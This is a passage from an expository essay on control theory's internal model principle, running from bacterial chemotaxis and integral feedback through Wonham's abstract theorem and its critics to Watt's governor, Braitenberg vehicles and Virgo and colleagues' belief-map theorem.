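They varied CheR the most, over a range of about 100-fold. Between 0.4 and 6 times the normal amount, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about 1 minute and the steady tumbling rate rose about threefold. The precision stayed at 1 within experimental error throughout. Changes to the other proteins gave similar results:

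| Change | Tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB at 0.4 times normal | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB at 12 times normal | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| CheY at 0.2 times normal | 0.24 | 11 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |
| No CheZ, which removes phosphate from CheY | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 ± 0.14 |
| Two receptors and four enzymes and signal proteins at 5 times normal | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

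The mechanism regulates only receptor activity, as the cells without CheZ show. They tumbled almost four times as often as normal cells and never corrected this, because CheZ acts after the receptors.

Many biologists had attributed adaptation to another feedback loop, in which active receptors speed up CheB by adding phosphate to it. Alon and colleagues replaced CheB with a mutant that lacks the part that takes the phosphate. The cells still adapted, with a precision of 0.90 ± 0.13, so adaptation does not require that loop.

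The error bars are also too wide to rule out a feedback loop without an integral that corrected 99% of the disturbance. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues measured signalling more directly in *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis* and found that cells with a single type of receptor lost precision at only 10 μM of the attractant MeAsp. A cell can lose precision by running out of methylation sites. If the cell in the example has ten receptors and attractant lowers the active fraction to 5%, even full methylation gives A = 0.5. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell.

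### From exact adaptation to an integral

The methylation level M works like the running total in a thermostat with integral control. When A is small compared with K, the equation for M reduces to

M′ = (V_B/K)(A* − A), with A* = K·V_R/V_B,

so M accumulates the difference between the baseline and the current activity. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that integral control is built into the structure of the Barkai–Leibler model. They also argued that any robust implementation of perfect adaptation needs integral control in some form. John Doyle, one of Yi's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine (2019) that the proof that integral feedback has this property "is an old theorem in control theory".

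Applying Francis and Wonham's theorem to a cell is awkward, though. The theorem assumes a separate plant and controller, and for *E. coli* its robustness condition would mean that adaptation stays exact even if attractant can act directly on the motors, which is hard to check in the laboratory. In 2003 the mathematician Eduardo Sontag proved a version without either assumption. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, considers a system with state x, input u and output y:

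x′ = f(x) + u·g(x), y = h(x).

The system *adapts* to a class of inputs if, for every input in the class and every starting state, the state stays bounded and y goes to zero. The theorem has these conditions:

- An exosystem generates the inputs, and its state keeps returning close to where it started. Constants and sine waves qualify.
- The output registers sudden changes in the input. More exactly, some derivative of y has the form b(x) + a(x)·u, where a(x) is never zero, and no lower derivative depends on u.
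- Certain vector fields built from f, g and h can be followed for all time and commute with one another. Linear systems always meet this technical condition.

The conclusion is that a change of coordinates splits the system into two parts. One part, the internal model, receives only y as its input and can generate every input in the class when y is zero.

To sketch the proof, suppose that u acts on the first derivative of y, so that y′ = b + a·u. Because the system adapts and the exosystem keeps returning near its starting point, there is a solution in which y is exactly zero throughout. Then y′ is also zero, so u = −b/a. With y fixed at zero, b and a depend only on the other part of the system, which must therefore generate u by itself.

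Sontag notes that some condition like the second is needed, because a system whose output is always zero "adapts" to everything and contains no model. The condition suits biology because a bacterium has to respond to a change before it adapts, whereas a car's suspension would ideally keep passengers from ever noticing a bump.

Sontag's example is a chemotaxis model with two receptor concentrations, in which y is the baseline activity minus the current activity. The sum of the two concentrations grows at rate y, so the internal model is a single integrator. He remarks that the theorem isn't needed here, because the integrator is visible in the equations. The theorem would be useful for choosing between candidate models of a cell when experiments show that the cell adapts.

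### Adaptation by feedforward

Cells can also adapt without any feedback from the output. In an *incoherent feedforward loop*, the input raises the output directly and lowers it through an intermediate substance. For example, let

x′ = u − x, y′ = u/x − y.

With u = 1, both x and y settle at 1. If u doubles, u/x jumps to 2 and y starts to rise. As x climbs to 2, u/x returns to 1, and so does y. The circuit has no feedback from y to x, so it looks like a counterexample to the claim that exact adaptation needs integral feedback.

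But the combination z = ln x − y obeys

z′ = (u/x − 1) − (u/x − y) = y − 1,

so z is the integral of the error, as in Sontag's theorem. When u doubles, z rises from −1 to about −0.31, and the increase of 0.69 is the total error that y accumulates along the way. No molecule in the circuit has the concentration z. The integral exists only as a combination of two quantities.

The feedforward circuit is also less robust than feedback that measures y. If y starts to decay twice as fast, it falls to 0.5 and stays there, because x responds only to u. If the cell makes x at a rate of u + 0.1, y is 0.91 when u = 1 and 0.95 when u = 2, so adaptation is no longer exact. The ratio is about 0.95, which the 1999 experiment could barely have distinguished from 1.

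Exact adaptation is therefore evidence of an integral in Sontag's sense, but not of a loop that measures the output. The evidence for a loop in *E. coli* comes from biochemistry, in particular from CheB's preference for active receptors. Exact adaptation also doesn't show which molecule holds the integral. Yeast cells restore their internal pressure exactly after osmotic stress, and in 2009 a research group used experiments and control theory to locate the integrator. Rutherford, in *Glycerol is the actuator of integral feedback control in yeast osmotic stress*, agrees that an integrator must exist but argues that the group assigned it to the wrong component.

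### Which networks can adapt

*Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (Hirono, Gupta and Khammash, 2023) reviews later work on which networks can adapt robustly. A computer search of all three-component networks found robust adaptation to a single input in only two kinds, incoherent feedforward loops and negative feedback loops. Mathematicians later proved that networks of any size that adapt this way must be built essentially from these two modules.

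Hirono and colleagues go further and cover networks with many inputs and outputs, without assuming particular rate laws. They look for *buffering structures*. A buffering structure is a part of the network that includes every reaction its substances feed into, and for which an integer calculated from the network's connections is zero. Changing a parameter inside a buffering structure has no lasting effect on concentrations outside it. They prove that every instance of robust adaptation that holds for any rate laws corresponds to one buffering structure, and they construct the integrators for each.

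A simple chain illustrates this. A substance X enters a cell at a constant rate s, turns into Y at a rate k₁X, and Y leaves at a rate k₂Y. If k₁ doubles, X halves but Y returns to s/k₂. X and the reaction that consumes it form a buffering structure. The integrator is the total X + Y, whose rate of change is s − k₂Y. Few biologists would call this chain a controller, and Hirono and colleagues point out that cells, unlike engineered systems, have no predefined division between controller and plant.

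According to *Noise in Biomolecular Systems* (2022), Gupta and Khammash proved that perfect adaptation implies integral action when two reaction rates define the set point. One molecular species can be enough for integral action if concentrations vary smoothly, but a network with random fluctuations needs at least two, in what they call an antithetic pair.

### Engineered integral controllers

Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2014), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, had proposed a controller of this kind. The cell makes one molecule, Z₁, at a constant rate μ and another, Z₂, at a rate θy proportional to the output. The two bind and inactivate each other one for one, and Z₁ increases the output. Because each binding removes one of both, the reaction cancels out of the difference:

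(Z₁ − Z₂)′ = μ − θy.

The output can therefore settle only at μ/θ. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich reported building an integral controller from genes in living cells.

A growing cell dilutes its molecules, so such controllers gradually lose the stored total. Suppose that μ and θ are both 1, that dilution removes a tenth of the difference Z₁ − Z₂ per unit of time, and that the output requires a difference of 2. Then 1 − y − 0.2 = 0, and y settles at 0.8 instead of 1. If a disturbance raises the required difference to 3, y drops to 0.7. Making μ and θ ten times larger reduces these errors to 0.02 and 0.03, so a fast controller can come close to exact adaptation without reaching it. *Synthetic robust perfect adaptation achieved by negative feedback coupling with linear weak positive feedback* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports another design. In principle, a molecule that promotes its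 own production can replace what dilution removes, but the compensation is exact only if the two rates match.

### A model of a constant

The mechanism of adaptation in *E. coli* was known before the theory was applied to it. But someone who knew only that the cell adapts exactly at many different enzyme levels could have used the theory to predict a slow internal variable that stops changing only when activity is at its baseline.

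The methylation level is the cell's whole internal model in the control engineer's sense. Like the running total in the room's controller, it models only a constant, and it contains no information about where the attractant comes from or how it spreads through the water. No one could infer the concentration from the methylation level alone, because it also changes with the amounts of CheR and CheB.

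A richer internal model would make the cell worse at finding food. When a bacterium swims up a gradient, the attractant keeps rising, and a single integrator lags behind. In the earlier example, if M has to grow by 0.4 per unit of time to keep up, A stays at 0.5, half its baseline, and the cell tumbles less often for as long as it swims up the gradient. A second integrator, which would model a steady rise, would return A to its baseline, so the cell would tumble at its normal rate while still swimming toward the source.

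## Wonham's abstract version and the charge of triviality

The theorems of Francis and Wonham and of Sontag both rely on differential equations. *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) proves a version for abstract automata, which pass from one state to the next in discrete steps. The proof uses only sets and functions, so it covers any system that can be described as a deterministic sequence of states. Cai and Wonham later included the result in the opening chapter of a textbook, and in 2018 Wonham condensed it into a short note. The note connects the result with an old idea about the mind and quotes the riverboat pilot who taught the young Mark Twain to steer by "the shape that's in your head" and ignore the one before his eyes.

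Critics object that the theorem's definition of "model" is so loose that even a rock on a beach can have a model of the waves.

### A counter beside a factory

Suppose a room shares a wall with a factory that repeats a cycle of three one-hour stages. In stage 1 the factory draws heat out of the room, in stage 2 it has no effect, and in stage 3 it warms the room. The room's controller heats on setting 1, is off on setting 2 and cools on setting 3. The room is comfortable in any hour when the setting number matches the stage number.

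The controller is a counter with no access to the factory. Its only input is a thermometer signal at the end of each hour, which shows whether the room was comfortable. If so, the counter moves to the next setting, returning to 1 after 3. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

Wonham's theorem describes such an arrangement with five objects:

- X is the set of joint states. Here they are the nine pairs (stage, setting).
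- α is the update rule, a function that takes each joint state to the next one.
- γ is the projection, a function that takes each joint state to the controller's part of it. Here γ(stage, setting) = setting.
- K is the good set. Here it contains (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3).
- X⁺ is a part of K that the system never leaves once it is there. Here X⁺ is the whole of K.

The cells of the table give the next joint state.

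| | Setting 1 (heat) | Setting 2 (off) | Setting 3 (cool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 (chills) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Stage 2 (no effect) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Stage 3 (warms) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

From any starting point, the room becomes comfortable within two hours and stays comfortable. Wonham's note requires this kind of convergence and calls it *internal stability*. The system must reach X⁺ from every starting state, and each state of the exosystem (here the factory) must correspond to exactly one joint state in X⁺.

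### Feedback structure and detectability

*Feedback structure* means that the controller runs on its own while all is well. For any two good states x and y,

if γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).

In a good state, the controller's next state thus depends only on its present state. This condition comes from the standard feedback loop, in which the controller's only input is the error. The error is zero in a good state, so nothing from outside affects the controller. The condition doesn't apply to bad states. When the setting is 1, for example, the counter moves to 2 if the factory is in stage 1 but stays at 1 if it is in stage 2.

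*Detectability* means that someone who knew α and γ, and watched only the controller, could eventually work out the joint state. For any two different states x and y in X⁺, there must be some number of steps n after which the controller's states differ:

γ(αⁿ(x)) ≠ γ(αⁿ(y)).

In the factory example, n can be 0, since the setting alone reveals the stage whenever the room is comfortable.

### The proof

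1. Take any controller state w that occurs in the good set. Pick a good state x with γ(x) = w, and let ᾱ(w) be the controller's next state, γ(α(x)). If there are several such x, feedback structure guarantees that they all give the same answer. So ᾱ is a rule for the controller alone, and it is the only one with ᾱ(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K.
2. X⁺ lies inside K and the system never leaves it, so the equation holds at every later step too. Starting from x in X⁺, the controller's state after n steps is ᾱⁿ(γ(x)).
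3. Suppose that two states x and y in X⁺ have the same controller state. By step 2, the controller will go through the same sequence from both. Detectability rules this out unless x and y are the same state.
4. So each controller state that occurs in X⁺ belongs to exactly one joint state, and following ᾱ in the controller is the same as following α in the joint system.

For the counter, ᾱ is the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, the same as the factory's cycle. Wonham counts this relabelled copy as the internal model. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* reinterprets such models in terms of beliefs.

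Step 4 matches the controller with the joint state, not directly with the environment. Harwood's post explaining the proof, *The Internal Model Principle*, originally went from one to the other without comment. A reader asked whether several joint states could lead to the same next state, and Harwood conceded that they sometimes can. Two controller states may then correspond to the same environment state and differ only until the next step. Internal stability, which the post leaves out, rules this out because it allows only one joint state in X⁺ for each state of the exosystem.

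### A cycle that needs memory

With three stages, each stage needs its own setting, so the result is clear without a proof. The theorem is more informative if the factory has four stages, in which it chills the room, leaves it alone, warms it, and leaves it alone again. The settings needed are then heat, off, cool, and off.

A controller that runs on its own cannot do this with one state per setting, because "off" would have to lead to "cool" on one occasion and to "heat" on the next. It needs two "off" states. The theorem implies the same. Stages 2 and 4 require the same setting now but different settings an hour later, so the controller's states an hour later must differ. Because the controller runs on its own, its current states must differ too. A four-state counter with the same rule as before makes the room comfortable within four hours from any start and keeps it comfortable.

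This example also shows why X⁺ can be smaller than K. If the factory is in stage 2 while the counter is in its fourth state, the room is comfortable because the heating is off. An hour later the factory and the heating are both warming the room, so it is no longer comfortable.

### Do the assumptions contain the conclusion?

One commenter on Harwood's post reduced the theorem to a chain of three correspondences. Joint states correspond one-to-one to the sequences of joint states that follow them. By detectability, these sequences correspond one-to-one to sequences of controller states, and by feedback structure, those correspond one-to-one to the controller's present states. So joint states correspond one-to-one to controller states, which is what Wonham set out to prove. The commenter thought this sounded like "assuming the conclusion".

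Harwood replied that this was about right. He added that Wonham also claims, beyond the chain, that the assumptions hold naturally when a controller does its job.

Faustino, in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle*, confirms the suspicion for a simplified theorem in which every state is good. There, feedback structure and detectability both hold exactly when γ is one-to-one. The same is true on X⁺ in the full version. If no two states in X⁺ share a controller state, feedback structure holds automatically, and detectability holds with n = 0.

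That alone isn't a defect, since many useful theorems show that two descriptions are equivalent, which helps when one is easier to check than the other. In the four-stage example, it is easy to see that stages 2 and 4 have different consequences and that the controller has no outside input, but less obvious that the controller needs four states.

Faustino's examples also show that neither condition is enough by itself. In one, a robot moves right along the whole numbers, one step at a time, and the controller's state records whether the robot's position is even or odd. The controller alternates on its own, so feedback structure holds. But positions 2 and 4 produce the same sequence of controller states, so detectability fails. The controller tracks the alternation but not the movement to the right.

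In the other, the system's state is a number between 0 and 1 in binary. Each step doubles the number and drops the whole part, which moves every digit one place to the left, and the controller's state is the first digit. Anyone who records the controller's states will eventually learn every digit, so detectability holds. But a number that begins 0.10 puts the controller in state 1 and then 0, while one that begins 0.11 puts it in state 1 and then 1 again. Feedback structure therefore fails, and no rule for the controller alone could reproduce the sequence.

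### A controller with one state

Suppose the factory insulates its wall, so that no stage affects the room any more. A controller that is permanently off now keeps the room comfortable. It has only one state, so feedback structure holds. Detectability fails, because the controller's sequence is "off, off, off" whatever the factory is doing.

Harwood suggests treating detectability as a rule for labelling states, so that two joint states should count as one if they give the same sequence of controller states forever. Wonham's note has a similar remedy, replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor". The merged states always have an update rule of their own, because if two states give the same sequence from now on, their successors give the same sequence from the next step on.

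In the insulated room, all three stages merge into one. The conditions then hold, and the theorem yields a one-to-one correspondence between a controller with one state and an environment with one state, which is a trivial model. Harwood acknowledges in a footnote that one can always describe both sides so coarsely that each has a single state. He replies that detectability fixes how coarse the description is, and that for some systems the result is not trivial.

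Under feedback structure, any two states in X⁺ with the same controller state give the same sequence, so merging leaves exactly one joint state for each controller state in use. After merging, every controller that runs on its own has a perfect model of an environment with exactly as many states as the controller has. For Faustino's even-odd controller, the merged world has two positions.

One can defend the merging on Harwood's view that it is unreasonable to require a controller to model a difference that has no effect on it, and a constant is indeed enough to regulate the insulated room. But then the task must determine how many states the model has. In the original factory, each stage needs a different setting, so any controller whose setting depends only on its own state needs at least three states to keep the room comfortable. Similarly, holding the error at zero in the linear room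 requires u = −d, so different disturbances require different controller states. In such cases, detectability follows from successful regulation. The abstract theorem assumes it instead, because its five objects do not include the controller's actions or their effects.

### The wire, the bicycle and the rock

Suppose a controller with no memory replaces the counter and receives the stage by wire from the factory's control panel. It always chooses the setting with the same number as the stage. The good states are again (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the system never leaves them, and the stage can be inferred from the setting. Feedback structure also holds, because setting 1 is always followed by setting 2, setting 2 by 3, and setting 3 by 1. So by the theorem, this controller has the same internal model as the counter, even though its sequence of settings stops if someone cuts the wire.

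The problem is that feedback structure requires the controller's next state to be a *function* of its present state, regardless of what causes that next state. In a perfectly regular world, a device that only copies the world meets this requirement, even though it works like the pilot who steers by the shape he sees.

Thobani makes the point with a bicycle example that meets all of Wonham's conditions. The exosystem is the terrain under the front wheel, described by its height and how much that height will change by the next moment. The controller is the suspension spring, described by its length and the change in its length. The change in terrain height halves at every step until it falls below 0.1, and then becomes zero. If the ground starts by rising 0.8, it then rises 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and is level from then on. A good state is one in which the bicycle frame isn't moving up or down,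 so the system ends up in the good set. Each terrain height gives a different spring length, so the height can be worked out from the length, and the spring's length stops changing when the ground is level.

Thobani denies that the spring has a model of the terrain. The spring doesn't use its correspondence with the terrain for anything, and no one could detach it from the bicycle and use it to simulate the ground ahead, because all its information comes from the ground at that moment.

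A weakness of the example is that the regulation is perfect only because the terrain flattens out by itself. A theorem about regulators could fairly exclude a spring that contributes nothing to the result, but Wonham's conditions do not.

One could strengthen the theorem by requiring that the exosystem have no causal influence on the controller during perfect regulation. That would rule out the spring and the wire. Thobani objects that people who cite the theorem as proof that brains need models do not check whether such a condition holds, and that some devices would meet it without having a model in any ordinary sense.

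His example is a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, out of reach, while a low one drags it down to the seabed. From then on no wave moves the rock. Its radioactivity decays steadily, so its physical state shows how much time has passed, and its location shows whether the first wave was high or low. The rock's possible states can be sorted into two groups. One contains "on the beach after an even number of waves" and "on the seabed after an odd number", and the other contains the rest. The rock is in the first group exactly when the current wave is high. It changes groups by itself, in step with the waves, and meets the conditions.

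Almost nothing in this argument depends on waves. It applies to any device with a clock and a permanent mark left by the environment's initial state. If the environment follows a fixed rule, the mark and the clock together determine its present state, because the mark records the starting point and the clock counts the steps since. One can always group the device's states by the environment state that accompanies them.

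Thobani considers whether a person could use the rock to forecast waves. The person would need to tell which group the rock was in without looking at the sea. He argues that nobody could store a list of the clock's infinitely many states, so the states in each group must have something else in common, and that there is usually no reason to expect this. The objection seems too strong for his own example, because "even" and "odd" is a short rule that a person with a radiation counter could apply, although the person would do the counting, not the rock. For a more complicated sea, the person would have to calculate the whole history of the waves, and the rock would supply only the date and the first wave.

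Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to succeed at a task. The counter comes closer to this than the rock. Its position determines whether the heater runs, and the room is comfortable because that position matches the factory's stage. If the thermometer jams and always signals "comfortable", the counter will still give the right settings as long as the factory keeps to its schedule. Thobani notes that a feedback controller is never fully detached from the world, because an error signal corrects it whenever it strays, but he thinks partial detachment may be enough.

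### Wonham's reply from robustness

Wonham's note has a second half, which many discussions of triviality leave out. It derives feedback structure from robust regulation instead of assuming it.

Suppose an electrician rewires the room's controls, so that position 1 now means off, position 2 cools and position 3 heats. The room is uncomfortable for an hour or two under the counter, which then gets back in step with the factory because it waits in each wrong position until the room is comfortable. The controller with the wire is wrong every hour, because it still goes to position 1 when the factory chills the room, position 2 when the factory does nothing and position 3 when the factory warms the room.

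The general argument assumes that the parameters of the exosystem and the plant can vary while the controller's settled state stays the same, and that this variation takes the exosystem and the plant through all their possible states. If regulation remains perfect throughout, the controller's next state must be the same in every case, so it can't depend on the exosystem or the plant. In the example, position 1 goes with stage 1 under the old connections, stage 2 under the new ones and stage 3 under the remaining rotation, and the next position is always 2.

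This does answer the wire and the spring, but the richness assumption is very strong. Taken literally, it excludes even the integral controller in the linear room. Perfect regulation holds the room's temperature error at zero, so the room's state can't take every possible value. The integral's settled value also depends on the actuator's strength, whereas Wonham's formula makes the controller's settled state independent of the plant's parameters. The idea behind the assumption still applies to the room in a looser form, because the same value of the integral corresponds to different disturbances when the actuator's strength changes.

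Robustness against a limited set of changes doesn't guarantee a counter, either. A controller could read the stage by wire and add a stored offset, which it raises by one (going from 2 back to 0) after each uncomfortable hour. It too recovers from the electrician's visit within two hours. While the room is comfortable the offset never changes, so if the offset is the controller's state, detectability fails and merging leaves a trivial model. If the state also includes the current position, the controller has a full model of the three-stage cycle. Distinguishing it from the counter requires a change that also scrambles the wire's signals, such as swapping those for stages 1 and 2. The swap doesn't affect the counter, which has no wire, but no fixed offset can correct for it.

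### Which conditions matter, and who meets them

The proof hardly uses the fact that the states in K are good. It needs K only as the set of states where the feedback structure holds. Suppose a counter advances every hour without any thermometer and starts one position behind the factory. The joint state then cycles through (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2), and the room is never comfortable. If we call these three states K, every step of the proof still holds, and the counter has as good a model of the factory as before. Similarly, Conant and Ashby's hunter meets their criterion for regulation even though he always misses.

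Harwood, who also lists seven ways to improve the theorem, asks for several changes that would close this gap. He wants the controller's actions to appear explicitly, along with an account of how the controller moves the system from bad states to good ones. He also wants the model to cover the bad states, since an agent that models only the good states could hardly reach them. The counter, which merely waits in six of its nine joint states, shows that a regulator can sometimes manage without a model of the bad states.

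Wonham's theorem depends most on the feedback structure condition, which makes the controller's present state determine all its future states. Without it, a controller could meet every other condition and have no dynamics of its own. It is also the condition that ordinary regulators most often violate. Suppose a household thermostat switches the furnace on at 20 °C and off at 24 °C, and the good set runs from 19 to 25 °C. At 21 °C with the furnace on, the furnace will still be on a minute later. At 24 °C with the furnace on, it will be off. Both situations are in the good set and the controller's state is the same, but its next state differs. Choosing a smaller good set doesn't help, because the room passes through both situations in every heating cycle. So the theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat, even though the thermostat keeps the room within its intended range.

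The controller with the Kalman filter fails the condition too, because the latest thermometer reading affects its estimate every hour, even when the room is exactly at its target. The weather and the thermometer readings are also random, and the theorem doesn't allow for randomness, since α assigns a single successor to each state. A controller that runs on its own can't stay matched to an environment that changes unpredictably. The Kalman filter tracks such an environment because it keeps taking in readings.

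The integral controller fits best. If time advances in steps, its running total stays the same whenever the error is zero, and for a given actuator each disturbance has its own settled total. In the linear room, however, the error approaches zero but ordinarily never reaches it, so the controller keeps receiving input. Wonham's note defines internal stability for a finite set of states, in which the system reaches X⁺ after finitely many steps, and omits the details for infinite sets. We could treat very small errors as zero, which is harmless in a stable linear loop but not in a chaotic system, where small neglected differences grow.

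## Devices that regulate with no evident model

Wonham's theorem does not cover the household thermostat or the other regulators that opponents of internal models usually cite: a steam-engine governor, imaginary toy vehicles, insect-like robots and small artificial agents evolved on a computer. Each does its task, and none has a part that an engineer would label a model of the world.

### Watt's governor

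A steam engine that drives spinning machines has to turn its flywheel at a constant speed, although the load and the boiler pressure vary. James Watt solved the problem with a device that windmills already used. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel, and two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage connects them to the steam valve, so that rising arms close it and falling arms open it. If the arms are half a metre long and hinged at the axis, they hang about 60° from the vertical when the spindle turns 60 times a minute. If the engine slows by 10%, they drop to about 52° and the valve lets in more steam.

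In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to attack the view that thinking is computation over internal representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would work through a cycle:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve and start again.

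Such a device needs a speedometer, a pressure gauge, something that calculates, and symbols for speed and pressure to pass between them. Watt's governor has no such cycle, because its arms move and its valve turns at the same time. Van Gelder thought that differential equations describe it better. If φ is the angle of the arms and ω the engine's speed, then

φ″ = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − rφ′,

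where n is the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. The engine's speed enters this equation from outside. The arm angle in turn sets the valve, which enters the engine's equation from outside. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, calls this relation *dynamical coupling*: at every moment, the state of each system fixes the law by which the other is changing.

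Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the arm angle represents the speed, and Bechtel answered each in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of Watt's governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that these explanations rely on the idea without using the word. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added arms that convert the speed into a motion that can. Someone explaining the machine to a puzzled listener would begin by pointing out that the arms register the speed.

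Van Gelder next argued that even a perfect correlation between arm angle and engine speed would not make one a representation of the other, and that the correlation is imperfect anyway. The arms take time to move, so their angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. They lag when the load changes, which is when the governor has to act. Bechtel agreed that correlation is not enough. On his account a representation also needs a user, a process that relies on it as a stand-in for something else, and here the user is the valve mechanism. A stand-in can be late or wrong and still be a representation. Bechtel took an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which a radiation leak detector's alarm represents a leak even though no leak has ever occurred and every alarm has been false.

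The governor's arm angle and the engine's speed continuously determine each other. Van Gelder's last argument, which he considered the deepest, was that the concept of representation is too simple for such a relation. Bechtel saw no reason why one thing could not stand in for another while also helping to change it.

Bechtel seems to have the stronger argument about lag and coupling. A car's speedometer lags a little behind the car, and the driver changes speed in response to the needle, yet nobody doubts that the needle represents the speed. But this gives little support to Conant and Ashby, because the governor's arms represent only the engine's current speed. They don't predict how the engine will respond to more steam or when the load will change. Some of Bechtel's critics also reply that the representation belongs to Watt, or to the person explaining the machine, and not to the governor.

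The internal model principle doesn't require the governor to contain a model, because the governor doesn't regulate perfectly. The engine runs slightly slow for as long as a heavy load lasts, like a car under feedback cruise control on a hill, because only a slower engine keeps the governor's arms low and the valve wide open.

### Vehicles, robots and evolved agents

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of simple vehicles with sensors wired straight to their motors. Suppose a vehicle has a light sensor and a wheel on each side, and each wheel turns at a speed of 10 minus the brightness on its side. If a lamp ahead and to the left gives readings of 6 on the left and 4 on the right, the left wheel turns at 4 and the right at 6, so the vehicle veers left, toward the lamp. It slows as the light gets brighter and stops when both sensors read 10. If someone pushes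 it closer, the readings rise above 10 and the wheels run backwards. The vehicle thus regulates its distance from the lamp without a map or memory. Part of Braitenberg's point was that observers tend to credit such machines with a far more complicated psychology than their wiring contains.

Rodney Brooks built real robots at MIT on a related plan. He controlled them with layers of simple behaviours, whereas most mobile robots of the time used their sensors to update a map and then planned a route on it. In one early robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the second made the robot wander, and the third sent it toward distant places. Each layer could take readings directly from the sensors, and no central map connected them. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, since it is always up to date and a robot can check it with its sensors. His robots did have some memory, such as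 timers and stored readings, so they are better evidence that a robot can work without a map than that it can work without any internal state.

Maja Mataric's robots moved through a laboratory as a flock. Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, reports her comment on a video of them: "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing." In much of the robotics research he saw at the workshop, systems likewise succeeded at seemingly cognitive tasks without explicitly representing what they were doing. Mataric's comment concerns only the robots' own collective behaviour. A robot with no representation of the flock can still carry a signal about how near its neighbours are, and it needs something of the kind to stay close without colliding.

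Randall Beer's agents are harder to interpret because nobody designed their wiring. In a study published in 2003, an agent moved left and right beneath falling objects and had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. A small neural network controlled it, and an evolutionary algorithm had adjusted the strengths of the connections. Beer analysed the agent, its body and the falling object as one dynamical system and explained the behaviour through their interaction. Activity in the network persists, so earlier sensor readings can affect later movements. Unlike the wired vehicle, the agent therefore has internal states that might serve as a model, but no labels show what its parts do.

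Virgo and colleagues cite work by Braitenberg and Beer as apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's theorem. They redefine "has a model" to mean that an observer can consistently treat the device as having beliefs, and prove that every good regulator has a model in this sense. They do not claim that these devices contain a hidden map that others overlooked.

### Regulation as a set that is never left

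The theorem concerns a device and an environment that interact in steps. If the device is in state x and the environment in state y, one step goes as follows:

1. The device takes an action r(x), which depends only on its own state.
2. The environment moves to a new state y′ and produces a sensor reading s. Both depend on y and on the action, and we can write them together as e(y, r(x)) = (y′, s).
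3. The device moves to the state u(x, s).

The pair (x, y) becomes (u(x, s), y′). This update is deterministic, but the reading may reveal only part of the environment's state. The device may never detect differences between environments that give the same reading.

The *good set* G contains the acceptable pairs. A designer who cares about a room's temperature includes every pair whose room temperature is acceptable, whatever the device's state. A biologist studying an animal may instead include every pair in which the animal's own body is healthy.

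The device is a *good regulator* if there is a set R of pairs that

- is not empty,
- lies entirely inside G, and
- is never left, so that any pair in R leads to another pair in R.

Virgo and colleagues call R a *regulating set*, meaning that if the device and environment start in R, the outcome stays good forever. The definition doesn't involve entropy or optimality. Unlike Wonham's condition of internal stability, it also doesn't require the device to recover from a bad start.

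### The belief map

Now imagine a person who knows only that the environment is in one of the states in a set B. The person takes action a and gets reading s. The states that remain possible are

update(B, a, s) = all y′ such that e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B.

The person works out where each possible state would have led and discards those that would have given a different reading. This is Bayes' rule without the probabilities, since it only separates the possible from the impossible. Virgo and colleagues call such beliefs "possibilistic".

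They also allow the person to forget. After working out the new set, the person may replace it with any larger set that contains it. For example, someone who has just read a thermometer may later remember only that the room was fairly warm, which is vaguer than the reading but not false.

A *belief map* ψ assigns a set ψ(x) of environment states to each device state x. An observer reads it as "when the device is in state x, it takes the environment to be in one of the states in ψ(x)". The map is *consistent* if these beliefs change as the person's would, with forgetting allowed:

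update(ψ(x), r(x), s) is contained in ψ(u(x, s)), for every state x and reading s.

Consistency alone is easy to satisfy. An observer can assign every possible environment state to every device state, which rules nothing out, or make ψ(x) always empty, which leaves nothing to update. The theorem excludes both cases by adding a goal. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states that are good when the device is in state x. Virgo and colleagues call the device a *subjective good regulator* if its belief map is consistent, ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x, and ψ(x) always lies inside φ(x). The observer therefore interprets the device as always believing that its goal is satisfied.

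By the theorem, a device is a good regulator exactly when an observer can find such a belief map using the environment itself as the model. To convert between R and ψ, let ψ(x) be the set of all y for which (x, y) is in R. The three conditions on R then correspond to the three conditions on ψ.

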